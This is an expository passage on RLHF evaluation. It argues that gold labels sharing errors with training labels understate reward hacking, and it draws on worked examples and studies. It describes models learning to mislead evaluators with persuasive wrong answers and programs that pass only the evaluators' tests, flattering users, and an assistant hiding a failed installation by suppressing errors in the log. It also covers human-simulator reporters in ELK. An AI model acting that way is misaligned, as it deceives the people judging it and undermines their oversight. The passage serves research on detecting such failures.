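The first term on the right is the growth of the true gap. So when the gold judges' errors rise with the proxy reward, the measured gap grows more slowly than the true gap, by Cov(G − U, r). If U, s, t and e vary independently among the responses to a prompt, that covariance is Var(s). The true gap then grows at the rate Var(s) + Var(t), while the measured gap grows at only Var(t).

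If the judges' errors fall as r rises, the covariance is negative and the measured gap grows too fast. This may have happened with the rubric-free judges in Mahmoud's experiment. If their scoring scheme penalised long answers too heavily, they underrated the answers that the training reward favoured.

Gold and training labels often share errors tied to a recognisable trait, such as agreement with what the user already believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that whether training makes a policy agree more or less often depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between agreeing and the learned reward. Under light optimisation pressure, the direction depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. Such differences in reward were common in their experiments and changed the policy's behaviour in every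 configuration.

Suppose a share p of the policy's responses has some trait, and these responses score m points more than the rest on average. The covariance between the trait and the score r is then p(1 − p)m. By the same reasoning as before, gold judges who overvalue the trait by b slow the growth of the measured gap by b · p(1 − p)m. This holds whatever the reason for the higher scores. Even if agreeing answers score well mostly because they are better, judges who overvalue agreement will still hide part of the gap.

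### A worked example

Suppose that the same raters supply the training labels and the gold labels, and that they overvalue confident answers by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model learns this preference and, unlike the raters, also overvalues long answers by 0.1. Optimisation raises the share of confident answers from 30 to 90 per cent and the share of long answers from 20 to 60 per cent, while true utility falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

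| Average over the policy's responses | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, U | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Shared error, s (0.2 × share of confident answers) | 0.06 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| Proxy's own error, t (0.1 × share of long answers) | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Proxy reward, r | 0.68 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| Gold labels, G | 0.66 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| True gap, r − U | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
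| Measured gap, r − G | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

The measured gap contains only the error about length, so it shows a quarter of the true growth. The gold average is more misleading because it rises while utility falls, so a developer who chose between the two policies by their gold scores would release the worse one. Collecting more labels from these raters would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.68.

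The gold judges can be somewhat biased and still get the direction right. If they overvalued confident answers by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the gold average would fall from 0.63 to 0.59 and the measured gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.15. The gold average falls as long as their bias is below about 0.17.

### Judges who are short of time

Two sets of labels share errors when the same cause affects both. The same annotators may have produced both sets, or different annotators may have followed the same guidelines, worked under the same time limit, or used an interface that made the same things hard to check. Machine judges can pick up the same biases from overlapping pretraining data. Limited time is a plausible cause in most human labelling, because checking a fact takes longer than noticing how confidently an answer states it.

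In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

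| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With the crowdworkers as gold judges, changing from cautious to assertive answers would seem to cut the error rate by 5 points, but by the researchers' count the rate rose by 12 points. The share of answers that the crowdworkers wrongly passed, minus the share they wrongly failed, therefore grew by about 17 points. This kind of reference error rises with the reward if the reward model also learned to reward confidence.

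The researchers' own count is rough. Judging from their percentages, they checked about 57 assertive and 48 cautious answers, so the rise from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent is only about 1.6 standard errors. The growth in the crowdworkers' shortfall is a little over two standard errors. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers had passed the usual quality checks. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, they gave the lower rating to an answer to a different question more than 97 per cent of the time. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the paper describes as good. But judges who overlook the same errors also agree, so agreement is not evidence against a shared error. The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for each pair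 of answers and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings, which came from different annotators. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound surer. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, the only model in the comparison trained with on-policy RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

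Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this more directly by comparing people's judgments before and after optimisation. They distinguish correctness, human evaluators' verdicts and the training reward, which correspond to U, G and r. They chose two tasks with a good independent standard of correctness. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs that the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

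The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced them. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten.

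| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If these evaluators had supplied the gold labels, G would have risen by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in U. The false approvals in the last two columns come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain them.

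The average gold label can also understate how much the evaluators' judgments worsened. With the first reward model, their overall error rate rose by 15.6 points after RLHF, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. Since correctness was nearly constant, they must have rejected more correct answers as well as approved more incorrect ones, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

Several checks suggest that the evaluators were responding to changes in the outputs. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward therefore contributed to the rise in false approvals,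 which optimisation alone doesn't explain.

In programming, the researchers deliberately built the reward to imitate the evaluators' own testing. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with the full test suite (0.49). After training, some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had no access to those tests. The programs had also become harder to read, which made the evaluators more dependent on testing.

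In the reading task, the overlap arose without any such design. The evaluators were not simply re-marking their own training labels, and the people who judged the arguments for the first reward model had no time limit. Even so, optimising against their judgments produced wrong answers that persuaded the new evaluators. Some of these answers were backed by quoted or invented evidence and argued consistently, whereas the untrained model had often contradicted itself.

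However, Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators a harder job than a careful gold judge would have, because three minutes is too little time to read a passage of that length. On the reading task, the evaluators made the wrong decision 41 to 43 per cent of the time even before RLHF, when random guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. The labels that exposed the problem also came from people, but these people had settled each question in groups of three to five without a time limit. Slower judgments can therefore catch errors that fast ones miss, at least where a passage or a set of tests contains the answer.

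### Shared raters and working conditions

Giving raters more time would not remove errors caused by their circumstances. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. The preferences of raters who share a contractor, schedule and tools might shift in the same direction.

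A small bias in the labels could have a sizeable effect on the policy. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two equally good answers. Across all the labels, the comforting answer then wins 53 per cent of the time instead of 50. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these labels exactly scores it 0.12 points higher than the other answer. With a KL weight λ of 0.1, an ideally optimised policy that would otherwise give both answers equally often gives the comforting one 77 per cent of the time. Gold labels from the same raters would also favour it 53 per cent of the time, so the reward model would match them perfectly.

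Under these conditions, hiring more raters does not remove the 3-point shift, even if each rater works alone. Correlation between raters also reduces the effective number of labels, just as correlation between responses to the same prompt does. In one of the paper's calculations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in a group. Their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters, so a confidence interval that ignores the grouping is too narrow by a factor of more than four.

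Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data on whether any of this happens. Their numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators, who do related but different work. Their planned pilot would look for comforting language in the outputs of three publicly available models. It could test the measuring method, but not whether raters' stress caused any comforting language it found.

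A developer who buys training data can end up with the same raters producing the data and judging the model, because some companies sell training data and also publish rankings of the models trained on it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated two such companies with language models in place of the annotators, GPT-4o for one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other. Each annotator wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same Mistral model on each set. Both annotators then compared the two fine-tuned models on 805 new queries.

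The model trained on Claude's answers won 60.9 per cent of the comparisons when Claude was the judge and 49.3 per cent when GPT-4o was. The test queries were separate from the training instructions, so the evaluation was held out in the usual sense. A customer who bought both training data and evaluation from the simulated Claude company would still have seen a clear lead that did not appear under the other company's judge.

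The difference of 11.6 points is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show which judge was biased. Nearly all of the bias was Claude's if the two models were equally good, and all of it was GPT-4o's if the Claude-trained model really deserved 60.9 per cent. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, 10.5 per cent for Claude and 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges work. But both figures are the same net disagreement of 93 verdicts divided by different totals, so they can't show that one judge favours its own style more than the other.

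The simulation also differs from reward modelling because the annotators wrote answers for the model to imitate instead of comparing responses, and nobody optimised a policy against a reward. A model that imitates Claude's answers may match Claude's taste more closely than a policy trained on human comparisons would match its raters' taste, but heavy optimisation could exploit a shared taste much further than imitation does. The experiment shows that a shared source can change the result of a held-out comparison, but the size of the effect for human annotators is unknown.

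### What gold labels still catch

Reward models make many errors that people do not. A reward model may exaggerate a slight tendency in its training data or apply it where no annotator would. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such errors by having a language model rewrite answers to increase one trait at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each trait, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers and used the majority choice as the reference. They then compared these choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

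On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the two answers in a pair differed mainly in one trait and a majority vote of three people is unreliable when the answers are close. But noise in the human labels would not make the reward models favour the traits that people slightly disliked.

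Jargon shows how an error can start in the training labels and still be visible to fresh judges. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. This weak preference may have had nothing to do with the jargon itself, because natural responses differ in many ways. The reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon, which people didn't share when they saw pairs that isolated it. Most of the error therefore belongs to t, and human gold labels would reveal it.

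For list formatting, by contrast, annotators had chosen the list 65.5 per cent of the time in the training sample, and people and reward models favoured lists about equally often in the rewritten pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of these pairs. If a policy learned to turn everything into lists, human gold labels would therefore show almost no gap, whether the lists helped readers or just looked attractive at a glance.

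Reward models and people chose the flattering answer at similar overall rates but disagreed on roughly 40 per cent of the pairs. The measured gap would be small because the differences cancel, but the average absolute difference would be large. If a policy learned to flatter only where the reward model scores flattery higher, the measured gap could reappear.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. People chose it about half the time. Because all three models share this preference, a panel of them would not remove it, even though they come from different companies. If the panel replaced the human judges, a policy that flattered more would earn higher gold scores than people would give it.

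Gold labels are therefore worth collecting even when they share some errors with the training labels. A large measured gap should worry a developer, because it means that r or G is badly wrong about the policy's current responses. If the gold judges are too generous on average, as they were in the worked example and in the experiments on confidence and persuasion, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. A small measured gap doesn't show that the true gap is small, because r and G may share the same errors.

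In the worked example, a developer investigating the measured gap of 0.06 would find the reward model's preference for long answers and could remove it by retraining. If length were unrelated to confidence or quality, a policy optimised at the same pressure would still give confident answers 90 per cent of the time. The true gap would fall from 0.24 to 0.18 and the measured gap to zero.

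## Whether labels can identify true values at all

Judges who take more time, fuller test suites and more varied panels can all bring G closer to U. But there are several reasons to think that labels don't contain enough information to determine U, so some gap would remain however good the labelling became.

### Values and mistakes in the same choice

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if a judge's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with U as the score, unlimited comparisons would determine U up to an additive constant.

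Now suppose the judge also gives confident answers an undeserved bonus b. Her choices then follow U + b, and her comparisons determine only that sum. They fit equally well with a judge who cares about accuracy but overrates confidence by 0.2 and with one who makes no mistakes and really does value confidence. More labels from her would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate U from b.

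Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot identify what a person wants, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function is consistent with the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs that behaviour.

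We can't rule out such explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that absurd explanations do well on this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, she wants to avoid everything she does and always picks the worst option. Each needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes her behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also gives another of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a judge who values true answers and picks them from one who values false answers but always picks true ones.

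Nobody would take the second judge seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest that anyone should. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational. A developer who trusts an unhurried expert over a hurried crowdworker makes one such assumption, that time and knowledge bring choices closer to values. This assumption is hard to dispute in the reading task that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used, because the passage contained the answer. The theorem doesn't refute such assumptions, but it shows that they can't come from the labels.

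Asking the judges which of their choices were mistakes produces more behaviour to interpret, and if their answers conflict, someone still has to decide which to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a decision problem and changed some of their minds. Other research found that the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values.

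In what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem", a researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved. He thinks it matters most when an AI system has to make better decisions than the people it learned from. A perfect model of those people would reproduce their mistakes, so the system also needs a model of the mistakes to know which judgments to override. He accepts that a crude model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be for designing a city.

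### Gaikwad's two worlds

The revised version of Gaikwad's paper contains a small model in which labels cannot identify the better responses, although he treats the problem as a shortage of labels. A share α of prompts are hard, and the world is in one of two states, + or −, which have the same true rewards on easy prompts but different ones on hard prompts. A label on a hard prompt favours the truly better response with probability 1/2 + ε in state + and 1/2 − ε in state −. Labels on easy prompts are coin tosses.

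Gaikwad proves that after n labels, any learner must expect to lose at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε),

in one of the worlds. Here γ is the utility lost by following world −'s best policy in world +, and κ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. Since the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, it suggests that enough labels would reveal which world is the real one.

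They never would in his own example, which has two responses and reverses the rewards on hard prompts between the worlds. The table shows one hard prompt with ε = 0.1.

| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better response | A | B |
| Probability that a label favours the better response | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a label favours A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The learner observes only the last row, which is the same in both worlds, so each label contributes a KL divergence of zero, not κ. Any choice the learner makes on a hard prompt is wrong in one of the worlds, so its expected loss in the worse world is at least γ/2 for every n. The published bound is true but far too weak. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, it guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.4 per cent of γ, when the loss is in fact at least 50 per cent of γ.

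Gaikwad proposes a remedy called a calibration oracle, a function that flags the hard prompts. He claims that a learner with this oracle can reduce its expected loss to η by drawing about log(γ/η) / (2αε²) prompts and taking a majority vote of the labels on the flagged ones. In the same example, the learner would need about 4,600 prompts, of which 230 would be hard, to reduce the loss to 1 per cent of γ.

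But the vote requires counting how often the labels favour the truly better response, and the learner doesn't know which response that is. The learner can count how often the labels favour A, but that is 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. The oracle tells the learner which prompts may have misleading labels, but not whether those labels are in fact misleading.

The formulas would work if the model were changed so that labels favoured the better response 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. Collecting more labels would then be enough, because they would be right more often than wrong. If the labels do mislead in one world, the learner needs a different source of judgments, such as the adjudicated comparisons that Gaikwad proposes for estimating ε. A single verdict from an infallible adjudicator on a hard prompt would show which world is real. With adjudicators who are right 60 per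 cent of the time, 230 verdicts would reduce the chance of error to 1 per cent or less. However, the developer has to know that the adjudicators are right more often than not, and can't learn this from the ordinary labels.

### What judges cannot see

A judge with sound values and reasoning can still give misleading labels if they can't see part of the result. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant tries to install software and the installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so the user never sees it. A user who finds no error message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the computer untouched.

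Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer 0. If a judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a clean log comes from a failed installation, she values it at −0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 99 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on her choices would learn the value of −0.5, and gold judges who saw the same log and held the same beliefs would assign the same value. The measured error for the hidden failure would therefore be zero, even though the learned value is too high by 4.5.

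Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this sort, standard RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to the judges, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. If that policy is not truly the best, it must either make its results look better than they are or sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail, or both.

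Lang and colleagues' model holds the judges' beliefs fixed while the policy changes. If judges knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, the difference between apparent and true value would disappear, because when a policy hides every failure, they would treat a clean log as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also show that a developer who knows what the judges believe can sometimes recover the true values from the same comparisons, but that in other cases the remaining ambiguity can allow arbitrarily large losses.

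Gold judges who could read the full log would solve the problem in this example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case where nobody can see enough. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The network presumably has to represent the swap internally to predict the video correctly, so the researchers add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on human answers about cases simple enough for people to judge.

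Two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator would report what the network has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator would work out what a person watching the video would believe, and report that. On cases that people label correctly, the two give identical answers, so they have the same training loss and testing on held-out cases of this kind would not distinguish them. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. A reward model that perfectly predicted its judges' approval would, like the human simulator, match their labels even when they were wrong.

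Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for labels that would separate the two. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that copied ordinary observers, but not one that drew the best conclusions any person could draw from the evidence. The second reporter would fail only on tricks that depend on something no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the predicting network might still learn facts that would take far more computing power to explain.

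Changing the reporter's training objective has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the assumption that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. But a human simulator could vary its answers by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that fit the video.

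These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Their examples show that agreement with human labels doesn't establish that a reporter is honest, but they don't estimate how often such a reporter would be dishonest.

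Even one outcome that judges misread can matter if optimisation is strong enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite set of outcomes that people value between 0 and 1, with none rated a perfect 1. They prove that a proxy can match people's values on every outcome but one and still lead to the worst outcome under unlimited optimisation, because the proxy can give that outcome a score of 1. In their example, two railway switches have four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so an error about one would affect less than 0.1 per cent of them.

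If people rate m outcomes as perfect, a proxy needs m + 1 errors to guarantee the worst outcome, since it must lower the score of every perfect outcome and raise that of the worst. These results concern which proxies can exist and don't show that training is likely to produce one. A lightly optimised policy may almost never reach the misjudged outcome, so Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, for example by choosing at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best.

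### Judges who want different things

Raters who see everything and make no mistakes may still disagree. Suppose an assistant can suggest one of three recipes: peanut noodles (A), a curry with an optional peanut garnish (B), or tomato pasta (C). The raters belong to three groups, and the third is allergic to peanuts. Each rater always picks the recipe they value more.

| | Share of raters | A | B | C |
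|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 25% | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Group 3 (allergic) | 20% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average value | | 4.3 | 4.65 | 5.45 |
| Share of comparisons won | | 55% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

A majority of raters prefer A to each of the others, so a gold set that records majority votes ranks A first and contains no information about the 20 per cent whom A could make ill. C has the highest average value. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the individual votes ranks B first if raters compare every pair equally often.

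Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that standard preference learning combines hidden differences between raters in this way. Its ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how many comparisons they win. This is because, at the minimum of the training loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a response with more wins needs a higher score. In the example, the fitted model predicts that 55 per cent of raters prefer B to A, although only 45 per cent do. If the raters had never compared B with C, the model would have ranked A first, so the winner can depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

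The reward model and the majority labels disagree here even though no rater has made an error, so part of the measured gap reflects the difference between two voting rules. More labels would make the percentages more precise, and recording who gave each label could reveal the groups, but neither would determine how much weight each group deserves. The comparisons also don't show how much more group 3 has at stake, and even the average in the table is based on the assumption that a point is worth the same for everyone.

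Gaikwad's revised paper includes a theorem for this kind of conflict. When three objectives favour three different actions on the same prompt, any action falls short of the best result on at least one objective by some minimum amount. But the groups conflict only while the policy can't distinguish between them. An assistant that first asked about allergies could give each user a suitable recipe.

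### What "gold" can mean

Many researchers treat U as a real quantity that labels approximate. On this view, gold labels are like readings from a good instrument, and the reference error is a measurement error even when nobody can observe it. This view suits questions with factual answers, such as whether a program works or whether the diamond is in the vault. For these questions, developers can make the labels more accurate by giving judges more information, and can check the labels on cases where they know the answer. The view is harder to apply to advice on how to live. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science would be more likely to show that the question of what a person wants is badly defined than to answer it.

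Others define U as whatever a stated procedure of careful judgment would yield. For example, three doctors might read each answer alongside the patient's full records, with no time limit, then discuss it and vote. Labels from that procedure are gold by definition and differ from U only because one panel may vote differently from another. A hurried verdict from a single doctor can still be wrong, but researchers can estimate this reference error by running the full procedure on a random sample.

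The difficulty is then choosing the procedure. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, the panel usually reversed its verdict when the researchers took the rubric away, so judging with the rubric and judging without it define very different values of U. In the recipe example, a majority vote would make the peanut noodles the right answer by definition. Philosophers have proposed more demanding procedures, such as reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their particular judgments until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call all such proposals "underdefined and disputed".

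In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target, arguing that they leave out much of what people mean by their values and that some values may not fit on a single scale. They would instead have AI systems meet standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A gold label would then record whether a response meets the standard rather than whether a judge likes it. If the standard for a cooking assistant required it to ask about allergies, all three recipes would fail if the assistant hadn't asked, however many raters enjoyed them.

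Negotiating standards doesn't remove the earlier problems. People can disagree about the standards too, and a rule against hiding failures is no easier to enforce when the log shows no failures. But if no single number represents the values at stake, and the average of r − U therefore has no clear meaning, a developer can still report how often a policy breaks each standard.

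## Testing and reducing the dependence

Researchers can't determine what people value from labels alone, but they can look for errors that the gold labels share with the training labels and collect gold labels that are less likely to share those errors. Medical researchers have long worked on the same problem, because they often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes.

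### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. If the cases are patients and the positives are those with a disease, the test, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent, misses 20 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The reference standard, which is used in place of the truth, labels 90 per cent of each group correctly.

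The first four rows below are the cells of the two-by-two table of test against reference. The third column follows the paper's example, where the test and the reference err independently. The last column assumes the opposite extreme, where the test is wrong about every patient the reference gets wrong.

| | Perfect reference | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
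| Test negative, reference positive | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Test positive, reference negative | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| Both negative | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Apparent specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |

Independent errors make the test look less accurate than it is, and shared errors make it look more accurate. In the last column, the test and the reference both classify the same 90 healthy patients as ill, so all 90 count as correct positives.

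If researchers know the reference's error rates, they can try to correct for them. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three formulas for this, all of which require the test's errors to be independent of the reference's. Let a be the number of ill patients who test positive and b the number of healthy patients who do. Then a + b = 260 and, if the errors are independent, 0.9a + 0.1b patients are positive on both the test and the reference. If 90 patients are positive on both, solving the two equations gives a = 80, which is correct. If 170 are, it gives a = 180, although only 100 patients are ill.

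Researchers can tell from an impossible answer that the assumption is wrong. But if the errors are slightly correlated, so that 100 patients are positive on both, the same equations give a sensitivity of 92.5 per cent, which is also wrong but plausible enough that nobody would notice.

### Error rates without a gold standard

Latent-class models estimate error rates when no reference is good enough to serve as the truth. They treat the true answer as a hidden, or latent, class and use verdicts from several tests or judges on the same cases to estimate how often each one errs and how common each class is. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

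Hui and Walter's design from 1980 uses two tests in two populations. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, it also assumes that the disease is more common in one population and that the tests work equally well in both. The probability that both tests are positive in population i is then

Se₁ · Se₂ · pᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − pᵢ),

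where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and pᵢ is the share of the population with the disease. There are six unknowns: four error rates and two values of p. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, because the four combinations of results must add up to one. Six equations are just enough.

Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 handles larger groups of judges. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the verdicts and estimating each judge's error rates from those answers, until the numbers settle. A simplified case with three judges shows where the information comes from. Let aᵢ be judge i's accuracy, the same for good and bad responses, and let wᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals w₁w₂. Writing c₁₂ for this quantity, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ for the other pairs,

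w₁ = √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃).

If the three pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the time, then w₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first judge is right 90 per cent of the time. (The verdicts fit equally well if all three judges are usually wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the majority votes to choose between the two solutions.)

Now suppose that persuasive writing misleads all the judges on a fifth of the responses. Each judge gets these wrong nine times in ten and the rest right nine times in ten, so each is right 74 per cent of the time. Any two judges agree on 82 per cent of responses, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90 per cent. The verdicts have exactly the same pattern as those of independent judges who really are 90 per cent accurate. Neither adding more judges with the same weakness nor analysing their votes more cleverly would reveal the problem.

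A model can include extra terms for dependence, but each term adds an unknown to estimate. Adding one term for ill patients and one for healthy patients would give Hui and Walter's design eight unknowns and still only six equations. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes the same problem, in which the data no longer determine a unique estimate. Researchers therefore need outside knowledge of which tests are likely to fail together, for example because they measure the same substance in the blood.

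Latent-class models can still be useful when the independence assumption fails. In the simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence gave biased estimates and unreliable intervals, but the estimates were still much better than those that treated an imperfect test as a gold standard. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption for panels of language models, because the models share training text and alignment procedures. Without it, the models' votes narrow the answer to a range of values instead of a single estimate.

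### Different people and different models

The simplest way to reduce shared error is to hire gold judges from a separate pool, with a different employer and separately written guidelines. Having both the training raters and the new judges label the same responses also provides a test. If G₁ and G₂ are the two sets of labels, the two measured gaps differ by

(r − G₂) − (r − G₁) = G₁ − G₂.

Both r and U cancel, leaving the difference between the two pools' reference errors. If the training raters give the optimised policy an average of 0.68 and the new judges give it 0.56, at least one pool must be off by 0.06 or more. The comparison doesn't show which pool is wrong, and pools that agree may still share an error.

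Changing the judge is easier with language models, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

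In the 71-model dataset, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more than two models of average accuracy. Someone who picks the most accurate model from each of three companies may therefore get a panel with highly correlated errors.

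Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that preserves each model's habits in choosing wrong options. In one comparison between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model, agreement above that baseline was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 12 questions that both models got wrong. The cause hardly matters for a panel, because a wrong option that misleads every judge does the same damage as a flaw in their common training data.

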